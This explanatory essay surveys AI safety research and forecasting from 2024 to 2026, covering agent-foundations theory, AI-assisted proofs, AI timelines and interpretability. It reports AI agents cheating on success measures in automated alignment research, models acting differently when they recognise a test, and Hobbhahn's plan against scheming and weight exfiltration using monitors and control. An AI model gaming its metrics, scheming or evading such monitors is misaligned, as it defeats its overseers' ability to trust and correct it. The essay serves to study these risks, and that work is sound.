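Several commenters objected that AI able to help with this research might have aims of its own. Anthropic also found a more ordinary reason for caution. When it had AI agents search for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the agents sometimes cheated on the measure of success in ways its staff had not anticipated. Anthropic still judged automated research practical where a computer can score the outcome, but thought that designing measures agents can't exploit was becoming the hard part.

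Theory has an advantage here in its formal proofs, which a computer can check whatever the aims of the AI that wrote them. But a computer cannot check whether a definition of "agent" or "trust" is the right one, and Resolution suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. One commenter concluded that the most important things for people to produce before a handoff were a way to verify the approach and evidence about whether it would ultimately work.

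**The head start.** Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but asked how much better. If the current direction is wrong, the notes could even do harm by passing on bad ideas. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found methods for reducing alignment failures, including deception, and that their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If AI could do as well at theory, it would have less use for people's notes. But these agents had a score to improve, and theory usually offers none. A supporter of Nesov argued that marking out a new area of research may be one of the longest projects there is, which would make it among the last that AI learns to do. In that case *g* would be largest where feedback is worst, which would also make it hard to tell whether the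 notes were leading AI in the right direction.

Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have invested years in theory will naturally look for reasons it still matters. A harsher critic called the argument "just cope". The argument does suit theorists, which is a good reason to check it carefully. But Wentworth had accused experimenters of much the same thing four months earlier, and neither accusation shows who is right. Wentworth and the MIRI theorists had chosen their work years before April 2025, so Nesov's argument could at most have given them a reason to stay.

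### Former MIRI theorists at Resolution

In 2026 some agent foundations researchers who had left MIRI regrouped at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists him, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as the team's members. Demski and Garrabrant came from the team that MIRI gave up in 2024. Eisenstat seems to have stayed at MIRI longer, since a copy of its staff page on Longterm Wiki still listed him as a researcher in spring 2026.

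Resolution gives short timelines as a reason to do theory faster. It thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to show in advance that such a system will behave well in situations nobody can control. It hopes to get more confidence from theory and to use AI to speed up that work. Theory and experiments together give researchers two ways to catch false progress, so they can safely leave more of the work to AI. Resolution isn't confident this will work in time, even if the AI systems have no hidden aims, because misjudgements about what to study can be very hard to catch.

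Resolution has far more funding than the same theorists could raise after leaving MIRI. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million from Coefficient, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. MIRI's whole 2026 budget was about $8 million.

Gillen is less hopeful than his employer. He wrote that his team's work, like most AI safety work, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying superintelligence was generally a higher priority. He hoped AI would speed up the research but didn't know by how much. He had worried that automating alignment research might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid this. His team is therefore poor evidence that Nesov's argument brought people back to theory. Gillen said he was motivated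 by curiosity as well as the danger, and that without curiosity researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve.

### Natural abstractions and Eisenstat's theorem

The team's projects include new foundations for game theory, a study of trust and legitimacy, and a theory of concepts. The theory of concepts builds on a theorem by Eisenstat that resembles Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

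Natural abstractions are the concepts that Wentworth expects very different minds to share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the example of a gas's average energy, which anyone predicting the gas would keep track of because it lasts after chaos has wiped out nearly all the detail about individual molecules. The bias of a die is another example. A person can estimate it from the first 1,000 rolls or from the second 1,000, and once they know it, the first set doesn't help them predict the second. Wentworth and Lorell define a "natural latent" as a variable with these two properties. They showed that if two agents make the same predictions, one can express such a variable in the other's terms, however differently each models the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in *Natural Abstractions* that whether real minds learn similar concepts is a separate, empirical question.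 Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the problem of organising information so that it is easy to use. Demski's *Condensation* explains it using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the notebooks are organised.

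Suppose fluid mechanics takes 30 pages, population dynamics takes 10, and both also need the same 20 pages on differential equations. The desk could use one big notebook, two notebooks that each contain the equations, or a third notebook for the equations alone:

| The visitor asks about | One notebook | Two notebooks | Three notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 60 pages | 50 | 50 |
| Population dynamics | 60 | 30 | 30 |
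| Both | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Three notebooks serve every visitor at least as well as the alternatives, so no one at the desk needs to know which questions are common. The separate notebook on differential equations is, in effect, a concept the two subjects share.

In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables *X* and the notebooks are hidden variables *L*. For any set of questions *S*, the cost can't be lower than the information in the answers:

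$$\sum_{L \text{ used for } S} H(L \mid \text{more general notebooks}) \;\ge\; H(X_S)$$

*H* is entropy, the average amount of information in bits. Eisenstat calls the arrangement perfect when the two sides are equal. He proved that any two arrangements that are close to perfect contain approximately the same hidden variables, so people who organise the same material well can translate between their concepts. This is surprising because, according to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, dividing a model of the world into concepts often seems arbitrary.

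The theorem still leaves a large gap for alignment. It compares ways of organising knowledge to answer the same questions, but an AI might need to answer very different questions than a person does. It also gives no reason to think that training leads a neural network to organise what it has learned this efficiently.

### Duleba's return to technical work

Gretta Duleba moved from communications to research on natural abstractions, the opposite direction to most people who changed their work. She had spent about a year and a half building up MIRI's communications team and had written its "Shut it Down" strategy, then helped Yudkowsky write, edit and launch his book. On 1 January 2026 she began full-time technical alignment research with Wentworth. She left MIRI on good terms around the same time and was waiting to hear about a grant.

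Her reasons were personal. After the launch she was "wildly underutilized", and she thought she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communication. She didn't mention a forecast, and her reasons explain the move without one. She also hadn't given up on a halt. When a reader was surprised to see someone from MIRI doing alignment, she answered that MIRI had never stopped such research entirely, and that people would still need a technical solution because a halt shouldn't last forever.

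Duleba had a strong background in software but gaps elsewhere, and had so far spent more of the year studying than producing new ideas. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave her about a week of material. She found that he had many ideas he had never properly written down, and she planned to write them up. By Nesov's argument, this work is useful because an AI can't take over a theory that exists only in one person's head, though Duleba didn't give this reason.

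### Theory that AI systems carried forward in 2026

In early 2026, AI was not much help with Wentworth's research. An answer to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, evidently by Wentworth, says that Lorell tried, on average at least once a day, to give a language model some of their work. The models were good at finding known facts and increasingly good at code. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together.

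A few months later Lorell used AI to prove a theorem that had defeated him and Wentworth. It concerns two kinds of natural latent. Nobody can work out a die's exact bias from 1,000 rolls, so the exact bias is only a "stochastic" latent. A rounded value of the bias is "deterministic", because either set of rolls almost completely settles it. Deterministic latents give much cleaner guarantees that agents can translate each other's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic latent *V* exists, there is also a deterministic one, *Γ*, that is nearly as good:

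$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X)\,\big]$$

*I* is the information two variables share. Each side adds up the ways a latent falls short of the definition. The constant *C* has to work for every pair of observations *X* and *Y*.

They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof with *C* = 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that invalidated it. On 11 August 2026, after about a month of experimenting with the best language models, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux* (Lorell, 2026), with *C* = 1,771. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

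Other people quickly improved on this, often with AI. Claude Fable brought the constant *C* down to 698, and later proofs lowered it to 517, 96 and finally less than 7. A separate computer calculation showed that *C* must be greater than 2, although Lorell's tests had suggested a value of about 1.84.

AI also disproved a stronger version of the theorem, in which *Γ* must leave no more shared information between *X* and *Y* than *V* does. Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample. Let *X* be a fair coin flip and *Y* a copy of it that is wrong with probability *q*. Let *V* reveal *X* with probability *λ*, and otherwise reveal nothing. *V* then removes a fraction *λ* of the shared information, and its other errors come to *λh(q)*, where *h(q)* is the entropy of the copying mistakes. A deterministic latent removes nothing if it is constant. Otherwise its other errors come to at least *h(q)*, which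 is 1/*λ* times those of *V*, and this ratio grows without limit as *λ* shrinks. The person who had wanted the stronger version agreed that it was false and turned to a weaker one.

The proof is sound. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, adapted Lorell's proof to that version and confirmed it with a stricter checker. But Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Another reader, who used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to more than two observations, reviewed the formal statements and was satisfied with them, then noticed that they covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he had intended. He later added the kind he wanted.

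This is good evidence for part of Nesov's argument. The AI continued an unfinished human research programme while people were in control, and the proof checker removed most of the need to trust the AI. People had supplied the definitions and the conjecture, which had taken them much longer than the month Lorell spent with the models. It is weaker evidence that AI can turn a vague theory into a practical alignment method. Lorell had not closely studied how the proof worked and hoped a simpler one would bring some insight. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents, but one of the people who extended it in 2026 didn't think it particularly important to the wider programme.

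AI has helped with less precisely stated theory too. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) extends its author's earlier toy model of self-sabotage, treating a person's present and future selves as players in a game. The author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. In *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*, a researcher gave an AI assistant two papers and a remark about chatbots whose interests differ from their users'. About 30 minutes later, it returned four complete theory papers, which the researcher thought imperfect but well reasoned. Deciding whether such papers are worth building on could easily take a theorist longer than the AI took to write them.

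## Reasoning models and moves into forecasting, advocacy and AI companies, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. Both were reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Some researchers took the two models as evidence that AGI was only a few years away.

### What o1 and o3 showed

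*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning improved o1's chain of thought, the text in which a model works on a problem before it answers. During training, o1 got better at splitting hard steps into easier ones, correcting its mistakes and changing its approach when one wasn't working. Its scores rose with more training and with more time to think about each question. This gave developers a second way to improve language models with more computing power, which they had mostly done by training bigger models on more text.

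OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 achieved mathematics scores that were startling at the time, though later models have far surpassed them. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for top US high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. On FrontierMath, a collection of harder problems, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%, according to a LessWrong discussion titled *o3*. A quarter of the FrontierMath problems turned out to be at the level of an undergraduate course or a mathematics olympiad, so the score was less impressive than it first looked.

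ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard for a model that relies on what it has memorised. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. By a later estimate, the bigger runs cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize still called the result a breakthrough, because it thought that building a bigger GPT-4 would not have been enough to achieve it. It did not consider o3 to be AGI, since o3 failed some very easy puzzles and seemed likely to score below 30% on the next version of the test.

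The scores mattered less for forecasts than the progress that might follow. In the comments on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argued that the main use of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. If o1 finds the right answer after many false starts, developers can cut out the false starts and train the next model on the clean version, so that it solves such problems quickly and can spend its thinking time on harder ones. Then they can repeat the process. Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself.

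A reader objected that a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can check a program or a formal proof, but most other work has no comparable test. Sceptics in the LessWrong discussion shared this doubt. One saw little reason to think o3's gains on well-posed problems would carry over to the real world, and took the huge cost as a sign of brute force. Another reader replied that it was a bad idea to bet that the remaining gaps would stay open, and that alignment needed the sceptic's help quickly.

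After o3, public forecasts for AGI came forward by only about a year, to mid-2031 on Metaculus and 2029 on Manifold. Both had already been fluctuating, and forecasters may have expected something like o3. Reasoning models therefore can't account for a large general shift in timelines that winter. They had more effect on people who already expected AGI soon and had been waiting to see whether some obstacle would get in the way.

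### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research, had given about a 30% chance that AI would fail to make good use of extra thinking time, but o1 and o3 convinced him that this probably wouldn't be a problem. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published on 2 January 2025, his median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He expected companies to be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year after that.

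He wanted to know what to tell a company that believed this and would follow his plan, but accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment, that governments would pass no major new laws, and that the companies would keep racing. He thought the world would then need at least two things. First, nobody should be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and the model should not be able to copy itself out. Second, the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be scheming successfully, which would mean pursuing hidden aims without anyone being able to detect or stop it. The company could then use this AI to do the equivalent of perhaps a century of human safety research in under a year.

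OpenAI's Superalignment team had also wanted an automated alignment researcher. Hobbhahn's plan was mostly about surviving the period in which nobody knows whether to trust it. He considered these measures essential:

- Keep the model's chain of thought readable and faithful to its real reasoning, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes ones five times as expensive.
- Monitor both the reasoning and the actions, using smaller models and simple detectors that read the model's internal activity.
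- Develop AI control in case the reasoning becomes unreadable, and test it on the best agents doing real work inside the company.
- Find out how scheming develops, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it.
- Build evaluations good enough to show whether the other measures work.
- Secure the company's computers and buildings.

Hobbhahn gave somewhat lower priority to improving existing alignment training, publishing companies' safety plans, and creating a safety culture that he thought probably existed only in the military. He ranked fundamental research in interpretability and in supervising superhuman AI lower still. He liked this work and wanted it to continue, but he thought trying to work out the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left. He suggested applying existing tools to likely problems instead. For example, a team could train a sparse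 autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few ideally meaningful components, and use it to build the best possible monitor for bad behaviour. He also wondered whether people should write 100 project proposals for AI researchers to carry out later, though he hadn't thought this through.

Hobbhahn's post is better evidence of the effect of timelines than most career moves after 2022, because he gave a date and ranked research by it. But he didn't have to change much to follow his own ranking, since Apollo already built evaluations and studied scheming, which were both on his essential list.

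Hobbhahn called his post low-effort and wanted people to produce something better. He also pointed out an inconsistency, that a company unwilling to lose more than three months might be equally unwilling to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. In the most substantial reply, a commenter argued that if the US government might still get involved, a short-timeline plan should include demonstrations for officials, people trained to explain misalignment to them, and draft proposals ready for when they become alarmed. The commenter thought Hobbhahn's assumption that officials would not react in time was plausible, but added that few people had foreseen how much ChatGPT would interest them.

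### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Hobbhahn took his picture of short timelines from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued for a similar one for years. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the forecast's date could mistake it for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 to work on policy. While there, he could not speculate freely in public, and the promised sequel about 2027 and after didn't appear.

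Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that his median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so a new forecast doesn't explain when he left. His timelines had shortened most between 2018, when his forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070, and November 2020, when he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030.

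After leaving, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His main co-author on the forecasts was Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who had started from much longer timelines:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
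| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland used to discount short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to be biased towards them. He gave several reasons for changing his mind, including faster progress on mathematics tests than he had expected and, by 2024, the output of the team's own model. He also thought one shift, from 2038 to 2035, came partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

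*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, describes how AI might automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They used trends, expert comments and wargames in which people play the companies and governments involved. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. The team said they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending either course. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

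Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because the distribution has a long tail. For example, if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and the remaining 80% is spread evenly over the next 40 years, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive later. When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed their doomsday, several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

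Kokotajlo and Lifland both pushed their dates back during 2025. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February, mainly because of an analysis by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of how far AI would still have to go after mastering existing tests. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly after corrections to the team's forecasting model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that progress had not been unusually fast, so fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a trend-breaking advance. Many forecasters reasoned the same way that year.

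In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That range does not account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

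By then they had begun to move their forecasts earlier instead of later. Kokotajlo brought forward his median for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

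Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. Someone who adjusted their career to each of this team's forecasts would have looked for longer projects in 2025 and shorter ones in 2026.

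The team was also moving from forecasting into advocacy. In 2026 it published a policy scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A" and a proposal for regulating AI in the United States. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this work had delayed their forecasts. In November they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, and said it was urgent because of the new date. Their policy work was already under way, so the date explains this urgency better than their move into advocacy.

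Some members of the team had done technical research before. Lifland had studied how to make AI models more robust, and Thomas Larsen had done alignment research at MIRI. Larsen moved into advocacy in 2023, more than a year before o1 appeared, when he founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws in Washington.

### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, on a team that investigated whether AI would come soon, advance fast, have a big effect and turn out badly. He wrote reports on power-seeking AI and on scheming AI. His estimate of how much computation the human brain performs was part of the same research effort as Ajeya Cotra's timelines. At the end of October 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude and the document that describes it, known as a constitution or model spec.

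In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move at length. He thought it might be the best way for him to help, and that his background suited the work unusually well. He had also been writing about AI companies from a distance for years. He was finishing a series of essays on how to solve alignment and wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas into practice, and what they were missing. He expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

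Carlsmith acknowledged an important argument against the work. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much, because the hard part is building an AI that complies with an instruction like "do not take over the world". He gave this argument some weight, but thought a model could also cause a catastrophe by following a badly written document, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. He also thought that much behaviour might fall between obedience and disobedience, and that the document would matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

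Carlsmith had more doubts about Anthropic itself. He saw at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building would destroy humanity's future, and thought the company might play an important part in that. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or get AI to solve the problem, and working it out in detail had made him more pessimistic. He supported a global halt until people understood how to build superintelligence safely.

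He went anyway. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can share alarming evidence, set an example for the industry and support regulation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought a person could do good inside a harmful organisation, so Anthropic's overall effect didn't settle whether he should join. A halt, in his view, would buy time for technical work that someone would still have to do. He had no real answer to the worry that Anthropic already employed too much of the field's talent, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

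Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish his other views on AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He said he would leave if he couldn't write as he wanted. He recognised that a salary and shares in the company could bias him, and planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought this was not enough, arguing that someone whose work might lead him to conclude that a model is unsafe should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

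Another reader thought the post made a complete case for not taking the job and was amazed that Carlsmith drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wanted him to work for a treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Most people who voted on the comment disagreed, though some may have objected to its accusation that he was rationalising. Carlsmith has stayed in the role. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, describes him as working on Claude's constitution.

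Timelines played little visible part in his decision. Although he had worked on timelines for years, he gave no date for AGI and didn't say that his forecast had changed. He thought the stakes were rising quickly as AI gained influence over society. He hoped that AI would be something more "normal", at least in the near term, but wrote that if it wasn't, humanity was moving "far too fast". When he mentioned timelines directly, he listed shortening them among the harms that AI companies do.

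### Advice to the wider community

In early 2025 several people advised the AI safety community to plan for AGI within a few years. One essay argued that much existing strategy was out of date, citing shorter timelines, reasoning models, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, enormous spending on data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap reproduction of o1's approach. According to the essay, people should now be able to explain how their work would have an effect within a few years, and should heavily discount any plan that needed longer. It recommended explaining the danger to the public, proposing policies that suited the new administration, investing in the use of AI tools for safety work, and taking jobs at the leading companies.

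The author thought that even someone who gave only a 30% chance of AGI within four years might make that possibility a top priority, since it would come first and preparing for it often costs little if AGI comes later. The advice depends on that second claim. Suppose a researcher must choose between a project worth *S* if AGI comes within four years, and nothing otherwise, and one worth *L* if it comes later, and nothing otherwise. The first is the better choice only if

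$$0.3\,S > 0.7\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad S > 2.3\,L$$

so the short-timeline project has to be more than twice as valuable in its own scenario, an advantage that Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions.

The essay's author admitted that there was "certainly potential for groupthink". Part of the essay's evidence was that nearly everyone the author knew with longer timelines had moved to under five years, but prediction markets had not moved dramatically. The author still wanted the community to be ready for longer timelines, and warned it against alienating the American left, which might soon be back in power. The author considered the specific recommendations much more speculative than the case for rethinking.

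The advice to join a company drew its most direct objection from a commenter, who wrote that openly available models had come closer to the best ones and that researchers inside companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. The author replied that this would change near AGI, when companies would become secretive and outsiders might not know what was happening. On that view, people should join early so that they are already inside by then, even if they get less done in the meantime.

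In April another critic rejected planning by timeline altogether. The critic argued that a strategy is too fragile if it has to change whenever a better model comes out. Instead, the critic said, people should choose something that makes sense on many timelines, such as campaigning for a pause, and spend less time discussing dates. A reader who otherwise had reservations agreed that people plan too much around a median year. The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland shows how little guidance a median can give. Their medians were three years apart when they published *AI 2027* together and four years apart nine months later, though they had worked from much the same evidence.

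## Interpretability teams turn to near-term safety uses, 2025 and 2026

In his plan for short timelines, Hobbhahn ranked fundamental interpretability research below tools that companies could use immediately. In 2025 and 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also shifted more of their effort to work that should help within months or a few years. Both had hoped to explain whole networks. DeepMind's team also published its disappointing experimental results, which makes it easier to separate the effect of those results on its decision from the effect of timelines.

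### Reading a network like a program

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious hope of reading a neural network the way people read a computer program. Each part would have a description that holds in every context.

Early work on image models was encouraging. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a neuron that detected cars by responding to wheels below a car body. Language models were harder to interpret because, although a few of their neurons represented a single word or concept, most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

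A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this mixing. It takes an activation *x*, the list of numbers that a group of neurons produces at one moment, and calculates how strongly each of a large number of components is present. It then adds the components back together to rebuild the activation:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of component *i* and *d<sub>i</sub>* is its direction, which has length one. In the standard version, training adjusts *e*, *c*, *d* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible over many activations:

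$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises using many components. A larger *λ* gives fewer components but a worse reconstruction.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts: cars at (1, 0), poetry at (−0.5, 0.87) and France at (−0.5, −0.87). A passage about poetry, with strength 2, gives the activation (−1, 1.73). Poetry and France both push the first neuron down, so a reader can't tell from that neuron alone which one is present. An SAE with three components in these directions can represent the activation as 2 × poetry, or as 3 × poetry + 1 × cars + 1 × France, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. With *λ* = 0.2, the loss is 0.4 for the short version and 1.0 for the long one, so training favours the short one. But a strength of 1.9 gives a loss of 0.39, slightly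 lower than the correct value of 2 does, so the penalty causes some error even in this ideal case.

Real SAEs are much bigger. Anthropic found more than 30 million components, usually called features, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Only a few features are active at a time. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal used a related method on GPT-2's attention, the part that moves information between words, and found about 10 to 20 active features for each word or piece of a word. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see its effect. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's researchers also linked features together to trace how a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates "Texas" and then "Austin".

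The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, though, so someone has to look at the texts that activate it and guess. The guess may fit only the strongest activations. A feature often fails to activate on clear examples of what it seems to mean, sometimes because a more specific feature activates instead. Interpretability researchers knew about such problems by January 2025, when Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. But researchers didn't know whether the problems were serious enough to make SAEs a poor tool for safety.

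### Google DeepMind tests SAEs against linear probes

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It found designs that reconstructed a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but it couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. So the team picked a practical task and tried to do it with and without SAEs.

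Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the outcome in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Many of the prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. This is a sensible test of a safety tool, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tricks in a company's training data.

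The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors in machine learning. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

An SAE probe does the same with the feature strengths *f* in place of *x*, and may use only *k* of them. The team expected this limit to help the probe detect new kinds of jailbreak. A linear probe can learn any accidental pattern in its training data, such as a phrase common to the old jailbreaks, while a probe built from a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to do so.

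The linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in new jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on jailbreaks it hadn't seen. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. These probes were worse on new jailbreaks too, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

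Other results also cast doubt on the value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), some of them from the same team, looked for advantages of SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns and badly labelled data, but simple methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers said they had really wanted SAEs to win, but promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Some earlier successes now looked weaker for the same reason. Researchers had used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

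After these results the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". It did not consider SAEs useless, but thought they had not proved useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. This decision followed directly from the experiments rather than from shorter timelines. The team's later view was that SAEs are good for discovery, when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and that researchers who do know should collect examples and train a probe. It acknowledged a partial counterexample, in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

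### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up reverse-engineering complete networks as its goal and asked other researchers to make the same shift. Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the paper, had been at Apollo Research when he helped write the January review of open problems. Nanda had already told Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

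Some of the team's reasons were disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switched off part of a network to see what it did, other parts often compensated, which spoiled the experiment. Current models also write long chains of thought, use tools and act over many steps, and most existing methods worked poorly on this behavior.

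Researchers also had more to study. By 2025, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising a test and acting differently in it. Researchers had also become better at building "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a particular fault. Because they know the fault, they can check whether a method finds it.

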